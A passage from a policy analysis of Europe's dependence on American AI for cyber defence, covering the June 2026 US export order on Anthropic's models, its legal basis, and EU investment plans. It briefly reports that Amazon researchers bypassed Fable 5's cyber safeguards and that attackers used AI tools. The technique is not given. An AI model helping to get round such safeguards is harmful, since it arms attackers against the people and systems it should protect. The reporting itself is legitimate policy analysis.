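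The other methods were familiar. A researcher quoted in Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack* says fake job interviews are a well-known technique. Binance's security software missed the malicious code because the code was new. The company noticed the theft the same day, but the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after they began. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total.

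According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Binance has since expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. Such detection might have exposed the attackers during the nine days they spent inside the engineers' computers. A conventional limit on the permissions stored on one of those computers might also have helped, because the attackers used those permissions to install their own program. Companies that respond to claim 3 by giving AI more access to their networks also give intruders another tool to take over, and a tool made in Europe would carry the same risk.

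### Faster attacks through old weaknesses

ENISA thinks speed is the main change. According to Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026), the agency's November 2026 report finds that the time between discovering a flaw and using it in attacks is approaching zero. An earlier ENISA paper said attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack in as little as 15 minutes. It also cited research in which intruders took a median of about 72 minutes from first access to stealing data, according to Spider's Web's *Unia Europejska ostrzega* (2026). ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, told the European Parliament that defenders are fighting a losing battle in the short term, Head Topics' *Enisa 2026* (2026) reports.

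The November report also finds that AI helps companies detect and patch flaws sooner, which many now do very slowly. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, and 43% had gone a year without a security assessment, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). ENISA rates the threat to the EU as "substantial", unchanged from its previous assessment. ENISA hasn't yet included AI in this rating, so it is weak evidence that AI has changed little.

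Chatham House, a British foreign policy think tank, disagrees about what is needed. Its November 2026 article *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever. But many of the solutions are long known* argues that most attacks use old weaknesses. The cases above largely fit this view. The supermarket attackers exploited outdated equipment, the Binance thieves began with a tampered download and a fake employer, and the spies who used Claude relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. Even at Hugging Face, only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. That article advises isolating any system that runs code from outside and monitoring login details closely.

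ENISA's figures for 2025 also support Chatham House. Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) reports that 51.3% of the 8,257 incidents the agency analysed were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Attackers don't need to find a software flaw to do this, whether or not they use AI. But most of these attacks did little harm, so their large share is weak evidence of which attacks matter most. The figures also predate the large improvements in AI in 2026.

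Whether an organisation gains more from standard security advice or from faster automation depends on how quickly it already patches. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw from 30 days to 15 minutes. A company that patches after 100 days was already exposed for 70 days and would now be exposed for almost 100. It would gain most from following the old advice to patch promptly. A company that patches within two days used to be safe from these attackers but would now be exposed for almost two days. It would need faster automation, perhaps with AI, to be safe again.

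AI can also make old weaknesses more dangerous by making them cheaper to exploit. If breaking into a small company costs €2,000 in expert time and yields €500, criminals will leave it alone. If an AI agent can do the job for €50, the company becomes a target even though its network hasn't changed. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that agents which work continuously and at scale are changing the nature of the threat as well as its speed. They want the EU to monitor such attacks in real time, invest in AI defences and rely less on American frontier models.

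Their case for AI defences is strongest for organisations that have to sort through thousands of alarms, as Hugging Face did. A small company with one neglected server would gain more from having someone update or disconnect it. Governments could use AI to find such servers across a whole country, but many owners would then need money for new equipment, as the supermarkets did.

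## The American order that cut off foreign users in June 2026

Organisations that need AI for their defence will often rent it from an American company. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered one such company, Anthropic, to stop giving foreigners access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Before the order, the case for claim 4, that Europe needs AI it controls, had rested mostly on what a foreign government might do.

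### Europe's request for Mythos

The European Commission began asking Anthropic for access to Mythos in the spring, soon after the company gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company and still had no access. The White House opposed giving the model to more organisations. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office.

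Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and feared leaks and bureaucracy. He said Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". If that was part of the reason, Europe could have improved its chances by hiring good testers, which costs far less than building a model.

In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides were still negotiating the type and scope of access when the United States issued its order.

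### Eighteen days of export controls

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
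| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered a bank in Frankfurt, a Canadian living in Texas without permanent residence, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

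Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An address or credit card shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship, and one company account may serve employees from a dozen countries. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

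The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed a few simple flaws that weaker models could also find. In one case Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

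Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. The New York Times reported that some officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. Neither Anthropic's account nor Sacks's suggests that the June order was a one-off. If Anthropic is right, Washington can withdraw a model over a minor problem, and if Sacks is right, more capable models will probably give Washington more reasons to intervene.

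Working with the government before the launch didn't protect Anthropic either. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department sent its letter three days after the launch.

To end the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. In a Reuters report, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which "reserves the right" to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks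 its commitments.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

If a programmer in Lyon sends Fable 5 some code and gets back a list of flaws, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. The Commerce Department's authority over the programmer depends on whether Anthropic has exported anything, which is unclear.

The department's earlier advice suggests it hasn't. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that a company providing computing power over the internet isn't covered by the export rules, because it ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau repeated this view in 2011 and 2014 and that all three opinions are still on its website.

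The letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for that fear, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in the world.

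The rules also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a question releases the model, because the user never sees its parameters or source code. The government could reply that a rival can send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the rules explicitly exclude finished programs from this kind of export, even though people can work backwards from them to something like their source code. The essay argues that the possibility of laboriously copying a model shouldn't make its answers a release either.

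Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, sees a better argument for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working exploit that the model writes might be controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

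Congress has acted as though the law doesn't cover remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to it. The two senators behind a similar bill say current law doesn't explicitly address remote use, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. In November the bureau claimed similar authority over the remote use of AI chips. The government's legal case looks weak, but that was little help to Europe in June, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey an order before challenging it.

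### Who lost access in Europe

ENISA had been invited to join Project Glasswing but heard on the Friday of the order that it wouldn't get access, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*, which cites Bloomberg. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) instead lists ENISA and NATO among organisations that already had access and lost it. But the same article says Anthropic and ENISA had still been negotiating days earlier, so Bloomberg's version is more convincing, at least for ENISA.

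Some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, which confirmed that they still had it. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the order didn't explicitly mention the preview and that Anthropic never explained how it decided who could continue. About 200 organisations had been using it, some of them outside the United States, but no European one has publicly confirmed that it kept access.

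Allied governments had little influence. The Next Web reports that Downing Street asked the White House for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Brussels had to negotiate with Washington as well as Anthropic.

*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) collects reactions from French politicians who disagree on most issues but drew the same lesson from the order. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister, warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be unplugged overnight. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella called for support for Mistral. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the order showed the need for technological sovereignty and that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

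Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Cohere, a competitor, stands to gain if customers leave American suppliers.

There is no public evidence that the cut-off let an attacker into a European network. Such a breach would have been surprising, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. The June order shows that access can be withdrawn, and how quickly, but it provides little evidence of how much damage a withdrawal would do after years of use.

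### How well the inference holds up

After the June order, many Europeans argued that a defence which depends on a foreign model can disappear when its users need it most. Attackers may be unaffected, since a spy agency can use its own model and a criminal can use one downloaded months earlier. A defender that had dismissed analysts or let old tools lapse because the rented model was better would then be worse off than if it had never rented one.

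The controls lasted only 18 days, but the harm depends on what the model is being used for as well as how long a cutoff lasts. When the order came, maintainers of open-source software already had at least 1,499 reported flaws without a known patch, more than a year's work at the rate they managed that summer, so a pause in finding new ones would hardly have slowed repairs. Investigating a break-in is more urgent. Hugging Face needed its analysis within hours during the July intrusion, and a two-day cutoff then would have hurt it more than a month-long one in a quiet period.

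ENISA also waited much longer than 18 days. It got Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic's offer, partly because of the order and partly because of the dispute over terms. Even then it couldn't use the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither could Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first foreign testers of the original.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because American users lost the models too. He argues that Washington wanted the models offline for everyone and used export controls because no other law let it act as quickly. Export law regulates what foreigners receive, so the order had to be about foreigners. Similarly, in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

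This argument about Washington's motive is good, but the partial easing on 26 June makes it less reassuring. American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back while their European counterparts waited. A European hospital also loses the same protection whether or not Washington meant to harm it. The motive matters mainly for what Europe should do next. If Washington acted from caution, better procedures and trusted testers might prevent a repeat. They would help little if a future government withheld models to win a trade dispute, as Mario Draghi imagines.

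European defenders still had other models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had done almost as well as Mythos Preview on a British attack test in April. But on 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Having two American suppliers protects a customer well if one company fails, but offers little protection against a US government decision. If each supplier had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 1%. If one government order could stop both, that chance could be close to 10%.

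Washington couldn't withdraw open-weight models that users had already downloaded. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that open-weight models had so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once published. Strong encryption became impossible to control for much the same reason, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), though the largest AI models need far more hardware than encryption software did.

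The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration that unpredictable restrictions could push allies towards these models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. Other news may have moved the price, but the senators' concern gives Europe some bargaining power, because the United States loses customers when it looks unreliable.

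### American chips under a European model

A European model would probably run on Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict it, though more slowly. An order to Anthropic removed a model within hours, while chips already in a French data centre would keep working.

American law tries to control chips after their sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule on rented computing as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. The rule concerns customers from China and certain other countries, so it does not currently affect a European company serving European hospitals.

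The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule went further. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the Biden administration claimed authority over the parameters of the most advanced foreign models if developers had trained them on chips covered by American export law. A French company could have needed an American licence to send its own model to Brazil. The rule exempted models with published parameters, so European developers could have avoided it by releasing theirs openly. A future American government could claim the same authority again.

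### What each remedy would have changed in June

| Remedy | Likely effect on 12 June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with Anthropic | None | The company has to obey American law |
| Agreement with Washington for named defenders | ENISA and some operators might have kept Mythos 5; the public would still have lost Fable 5 | Washington could cancel it |
| Open-weight model held in reserve | Urgent work continues at lower quality | Users need computers and practice, and depend on others for new versions |
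| European model about a year behind | Much the same as an open-weight reserve | Costs far more than downloading a model |
| European frontier model | Little disruption | Doesn't exist, and would take years and enormous sums |

The easing of 26 June shows how an agreement with Washington could work. Lutnick listed organisations that no longer needed a licence, and their foreign employees could use the model too. Anthropic can check a list of organisations much more easily than the nationality of millions of users. If ENISA and Europe's main hospital and electricity operators had been on such a list beforehand, they might have kept access throughout. Britain's request failed, but it came during a dispute, when Washington had little reason to grant exceptions.

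An agreement could also require the US to give notice before cutting off access. Thirty days' notice would have been enough in June, since the dispute ended after 18 days, but a government that thinks it faces an emergency is unlikely to wait. An agreement costs little and gives access to the best AI model, but only for as long as Washington chooses to honor it.

A model held in reserve is worse for ordinary use but much more dependable in a crisis, as Hugging Face showed when it fell back on GLM-5.2 a month after the order. To do the same, a hospital group would need the hardware, a tested copy of the model and people who had practised with it. The model would also become outdated. ENISA expected open-weight models to match Mythos only by about mid-2027, and China's proposed export controls could delay future versions.

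Building models in Europe would have made the least difference in June for the money spent. Mistral didn't release Large 4 until October, and even that model wouldn't have replaced Mythos. A European developer that can build models at the level of Large 4 is still worth having in case China stops making its models available abroad.

How much Europe should pay for protection depends mostly on how long it expects a cut-off to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newest American models prevent €10 billion more damage a year in Europe than the best available fallback, and that there is a 20% chance of a cut-off each year. If cut-offs last 18 days, the average loss is about €100 million a year, which might justify a reserve but not a frontier model. If they last a year, the average loss is €2 billion. A government that cut access to pressure Europe could also do so while Europe was under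 attack, which would make even a short cut-off far more expensive.

Washington could not cut off access to a European frontier model by giving orders to an American developer, but European authorities might withdraw the model themselves. Christakis notes that they too would have come under pressure to act if warned that a powerful model's safeguards had failed. They could at least decide in advance to let hospitals and ENISA keep access while they investigated.

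## European Union investment plans from 2025 to 2026

The EU was already planning large AI investments when Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. It made its biggest pledge in February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. Officials justified the pledge mainly on economic grounds and have since added security reasons, but most of the planned public money is still for the computing centres announced that February.

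### The €200 billion pledge

Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. EU officials use this word for totals that include the private investment they hope to attract as well as public money. Communications of the ACM points out that much of the €200 billion has to come from private sources.

Tech Policy Press divides the total into two parts. Private investors, including the American firms Blackstone and KKR, pledged €150 billion over five years through the EU AI Champions Initiative. More than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, also backed the pledges, according to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025). The Commission drew the other €50 billion from existing programmes, probably with contributions from member states.

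The private pledge averages €30 billion a year. Stanford HAI counted only $20.9 billion of private AI investment in all of Europe in 2025, so either the pledge includes things that HAI leaves out, such as companies' own data centres, or the investors started slowly. It is also unclear how much of the money is new, because investors could count stakes in European AI companies that they already planned to buy.

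Much of the public money comes from existing funds. *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (European Commission, 2025) states that the first money will come from existing EU programmes for research, digital technology and investment, and that countries can add regional development funds. The Council of the European Union (2025) later clarified how governments could also use what was left of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. If a region spends €50 million of its EU money on a data centre instead of a railway, investment in AI rises, but total public investment stays the same. New public money would have to come mainly from national budgets or from the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on.

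There is no reliable total for what the EU and its partners have spent so far. EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), a guest article by the research group Open Future, reports that outsiders can verify very little of the €200 billion. EU officials declined to discuss progress with Communications of the ACM. The EU has not yet bought any computing time from the gigafactories, because it will pay only once they open.

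### AI factories and gigafactories

An AI factory is a public supercomputing centre with staff who help researchers, start-ups and smaller companies use AI. EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers, reports in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that it oversees 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas". Some are running and others are still being built. In 2025 the Commission put EU and national support for AI factories at €10 billion and called it the largest public investment in AI in the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with China's much larger state funding for AI companies, unless the Commission meant a single programme.

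Gigafactories are much larger, and private companies will build and run most of them. The Commission first planned four and now plans up to seven, in two sizes. The table is based on EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) and shows the latest deadlines.

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
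| Minimum capacity at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

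At these minimums, the seven gigafactories would start with 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 600,000. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful AI factory, has about 24,000. The gigafactories would be modest by American standards, since Elon Musk's Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025. All seven together might have less computing power than the chips that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

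EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, and the Commission estimates that the whole programme will cost about €30 billion. The EU would pay up to €5 billion, national governments would at least match that, and private investors would supply €20 billion or more. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is available now. The other €4 billion and the expansion to full size depend on the next EU budget.

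Even the €5 billion may be too high. The EU can contribute at most 17% of what a gigafactory spends on computing equipment, so a large one would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. One that spent €4 billion would get at most €680 million.

The public money will buy computing time, which the EU and national governments promise to purchase for five years after a gigafactory opens. This gives investors some guaranteed income and makes it easier to borrow. The owners pay to build and run the gigafactories. The arrangement protects taxpayers if nothing is built, but it leaves most of the capacity with companies that have to find other customers.

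### Delays and customers

The gigafactories are behind schedule. The European Commission says an informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 locations in 16 countries, when it had expected four or five proposals. The Commission hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025, but formal bidding opened only on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU has since extended the original deadline of 12 November for both sizes of gigafactory.

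Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said governments had asked for more time to organise financing and contracts, and hoped projects could start within a year. Von der Leyen insisted on 30 November that there could be no more delays. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for the large gigafactories now have until 30 December, after an earlier deadline of 3 December.

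A company has up to 18 months after signing a contract to open its gigafactory, so one that signs in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028. ENISA expected open-weight models to match Mythos by about mid-2027, so the gigafactories will probably miss the period when European defenders most urgently need to patch.

Researchers, start-ups and public bodies will be able to use the computing time that governments buy, and the owners can sell the rest. A company under European control must lead each project, and data about the centre's operations must stay in the EU under European law. However, large commercial customers, including American cloud companies, may run their own services on the capacity they rent without meeting all of these sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC JU accepts this because such customers could help a new gigafactory cover its costs. The owners must still screen all users.

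The gigafactories will also use American chips, at least at first. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware. Bidders are expected to have European software running within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. A gigafactory could have offered open-weight models to customers who lost Fable 5 in June, though it would remain vulnerable to a halt in chip deliveries. Gigafactories also aren't required to be able to handle classified information, so they may be of limited use to intelligence agencies.

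### The July 2026 action plan

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. The plan aims to give European defenders safe access to frontier AI, prepare organisations for AI-enabled attacks, and build up Europe's own AI for cyber defence.

For the first objective, the Commission and ENISA are to write guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It will set out who should qualify, such as hospitals and national agencies, and what security they need. It should also explain what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states.

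The guidance won't bind developers or the US Commerce Department. It could still be useful, because a list of vetted European defenders would give Brussels something specific to negotiate over before the next dispute.

ENISA and the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, are also to set up a secure testing platform. A hospital group or an electricity company could use it to see how well a model finds flaws or responds to an intruder on a simulated network, without risking real equipment. The platform will mostly reuse existing cyber ranges. Participants have to arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so an organisation without access to Mythos 5 couldn't test it there. The cost could also be an obstacle for the smaller manufacturers that ENISA worries about.

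A separate European team will evaluate the models themselves for dangerous abilities, but not until 2027. The Commission notes that most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere. If the EU waited so long for Mythos partly because its testers were unproven, this team could improve the EU's access to future models.

The second objective deals with patching. ENISA is to run a trial campaign that matches important open-source projects with sponsors, who could lend the maintainers skilled staff or AI tools. Sponsorship is voluntary, and the plan sets no budget for the campaign. ENISA will also improve Europe's vulnerability database. The Commission recognises that installing fixes is harder than publishing them, and organisations are to get clearer guidance on which flaws to fix first.

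The third objective gets most of the money:

- About €200 million from existing EU research and digital programmes, by the end of the current budget in 2027, for AI that detects attacks, responds to them and repairs systems, and for the security of AI itself.
- Some of a €100 million investment in defence technology start-ups, which can include cybersecurity and AI companies.
- A competition to build AI that helps security teams repair flaws, with no stated prize.
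- Computing time at the AI factories for testing and running models for cyber defence.

The last item is the most direct link between Europe's computing centres and its security. A public computing centre could keep a tested open-weight model ready for an emergency, so that a hospital without suitable hardware could do what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. This would not need a gigafactory, but someone would have to reserve the capacity in advance. The plan gives no date or quantity for the computing time.

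The Commission also wants European frontier models, so that Europe doesn't depend on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It estimates this would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. It has awarded computing time to a group called EUROPA to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. That would be useful for public services, but supporting more languages doesn't make a model better at finding flaws in software such as Linux.

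Five of the nine main actions are due in the last quarter of 2026, including the access guidance, the testing platform and the open-source trial.

### The Snabe blueprint

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a much broader plan. The Commission had expected his report in March 2027 but brought the first recommendations forward because AI was advancing quickly.

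The blueprint has ten initiatives. Six are for particular sectors: health, transport, farming, advanced manufacturing, robotics, and defence and space, where Snabe wants armed forces to build AI into everything they do. The other four cover AI models, governance, energy and computing, and chips. ABC Color reports these goals for 2030, among others:

- Europe has 15% of the world's AI compute, up from less than 5%.
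- 7% of Europeans use driverless vehicles.
- Large engineering companies routinely use European industrial models and AI agents for design and production.
- An AI "co-farmer" can help run a whole farm.

Snabe also wants stronger European frontier models for research and cybersecurity, a European centre for designing chips, and a way for companies to switch between AI suppliers without rebuilding their systems. According to Key4biz, the aim is to build enough European capacity to keep a choice of suppliers, without competing in every part of the industry. That is close to Draghi's position.

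The blueprint is advice that represents Snabe's views and doesn't commit the Commission, which will review progress in March 2027. Snabe is an unpaid adviser with a background in the industry who suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the American AI company C3.ai for the duration of his mandate, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*.

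Snabe expects private investors to pay for most of the computing capacity and public money to reduce their long-term risk. StartupCafe reports that the Commission had proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund the week before to address Europe's lack of investment in technology.

### What a 15% share would take

The cost of reaching the 15% goal depends on how fast everyone else builds, because the goal is a share of world capacity. To go from 5% to 15%, Europe's capacity has to grow by three times the factor that the world's does. If world capacity doubles every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it grows 16-fold, so Europe's has to grow 48-fold.

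*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months (about 2.5-fold a year), while their hardware cost doubled every year. Total world capacity may grow more slowly than the leading machines' performance, so the table below also includes two lower, illustrative rates.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that was 10% of the world total, the world had about 20 million and Europe, at 5%, had about 1 million, which is the starting point for the cost estimate. The price, based on the gigafactories, is about €50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings (€30 billion for 600,000). At the rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, performance grows 16-fold in three years and cost grows eightfold, so the price of the same performance halves every three years. After four years, an H100-equivalent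 would cost about €20,000.

| Yearly growth in world capacity | World growth, 2026–2030 | European growth needed | European growth per year | Extra H100-equivalents in Europe | Cost at the 2030 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 15-fold | 2.0-fold | 14 million | €280 billion |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 48-fold | 2.6-fold | 47 million | €940 billion |
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 40-fold | 121-fold | 3.3-fold | 120 million | €2.4 trillion |

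In the middle row, Europe goes from 1 million to 48 million H100-equivalents. The extra 47 million cost €20,000 each, or €940 billion in total. About €300 billion of that would only keep Europe's share at 5%.

World spending gives a rough check on which row is realistic. At the same price, the bottom row would require the world to spend about €16 trillion over four years, or €4 trillion a year, which is hard to believe. The top row would require only about €400 billion a year, less than the combined 2026 spending forecast for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The middle row would require about €1.5 trillion a year, which is high but possible if spending keeps rising as it has since 2024. About €1 trillion is therefore a reasonable guess for Europe.

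This cost estimate is only a guess. Europe would have to buy many of the chips before 2030, at higher prices, and replace some that wear out. But the gigafactories may install more than the minimum for their €30 billion, which would make €50,000 per H100-equivalent too high. The EU's current compute is also uncertain. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute. Adding 600,000 H100-equivalents would do that only if the EU now has fewer than 600,000.

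These uncertainties do not change the scale of the problem. In the middle row, the seven gigafactories at their minimum size would make up about 0.2% of world capacity in 2030. Electricity could be as big an obstacle as money. A large gigafactory needs 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Even if that falls by 60%, 47 million H100-equivalents would need 28 gigawatts, as much as almost 190 large gigafactories.

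Von der Leyen told a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November that Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If world capacity grew slowly, €500 billion would pay for the 15% goal, but in the middle row it would pay for only about half. Technological sovereignty also includes chips, cloud services and models.

Europe could also reach 15% without gaining much control. If Snabe's target, like the usual 5% figure, counts every data centre in Europe, American cloud companies could meet it by building in Spain and Sweden. Those data centres would bring jobs and tax revenue, and European governments would have some power over them, but their owners would still have to obey US government orders.

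### Security and industrial policy

The Commission's reasons for spending have changed. The February 2025 launch text for InvestAI mentions health care, research, competitiveness and growth, but not cyberattacks, the United States or China. In Paris, however, von der Leyen said that "the AI race is far from over". Later documents put more emphasis on sovereignty, and the July 2026 plan is explicitly about security. This order suggests that the computing programme began as industrial policy and that the security argument was added later. That argument may still be right, but it didn't determine what the EU planned to build.

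| Item | Main official reasons | Likely effect on cyber defence by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | Economic: help for start-ups, smaller companies and researchers | Useful if security teams can reserve computing time |
| Gigafactories | Economic, plus sovereignty: productivity, frontier models, demand for European chips | Small, because they open late |
| Access guidance, testing platform and evaluation team | Security | Direct, if developers and Washington cooperate |
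| Open-source campaign, patching guidance and repair competition | Security | Direct, and probably the largest for the money |
| European frontier models | Both | Uncertain, and very expensive |
| Snabe's plans for health, transport, farming and manufacturing | Economic | Little, and more connected machines could give attackers more targets |

Most of the money is in the economic rows. The €200 million for AI-powered cybersecurity is less than 1% of the planned cost of the gigafactories. A country that wants drug companies to develop medicines with AI may still have good reason to support the gigafactories, and a larger European AI industry would train people who could later work in security. But these benefits need their own estimates of growth and jobs, which fear of cyberattacks can't replace.

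Share of world compute is a poor target for cyber defence, because a new data centre in Texas lowers Europe's share without weakening a European hospital's defences. Better targets would be the number of days critical services take to install an urgent patch, or the number of hospitals that can switch to a model they control within a few hours. Neither is among the blueprint's reported goals for 2030.

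The EU's opening contribution of €100 million to one medium gigafactory would pay 1,000 software engineers €100,000 each for a year. If each finished one open-source patch a month, they would produce about 230 a week, ten times as many as maintainers are known to have released for Anthropic's reports between May and November. Maintainers would still have to check the patches and hospitals would have to install them, so some of the money should fund that work too.

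## AI in Europe's armed forces

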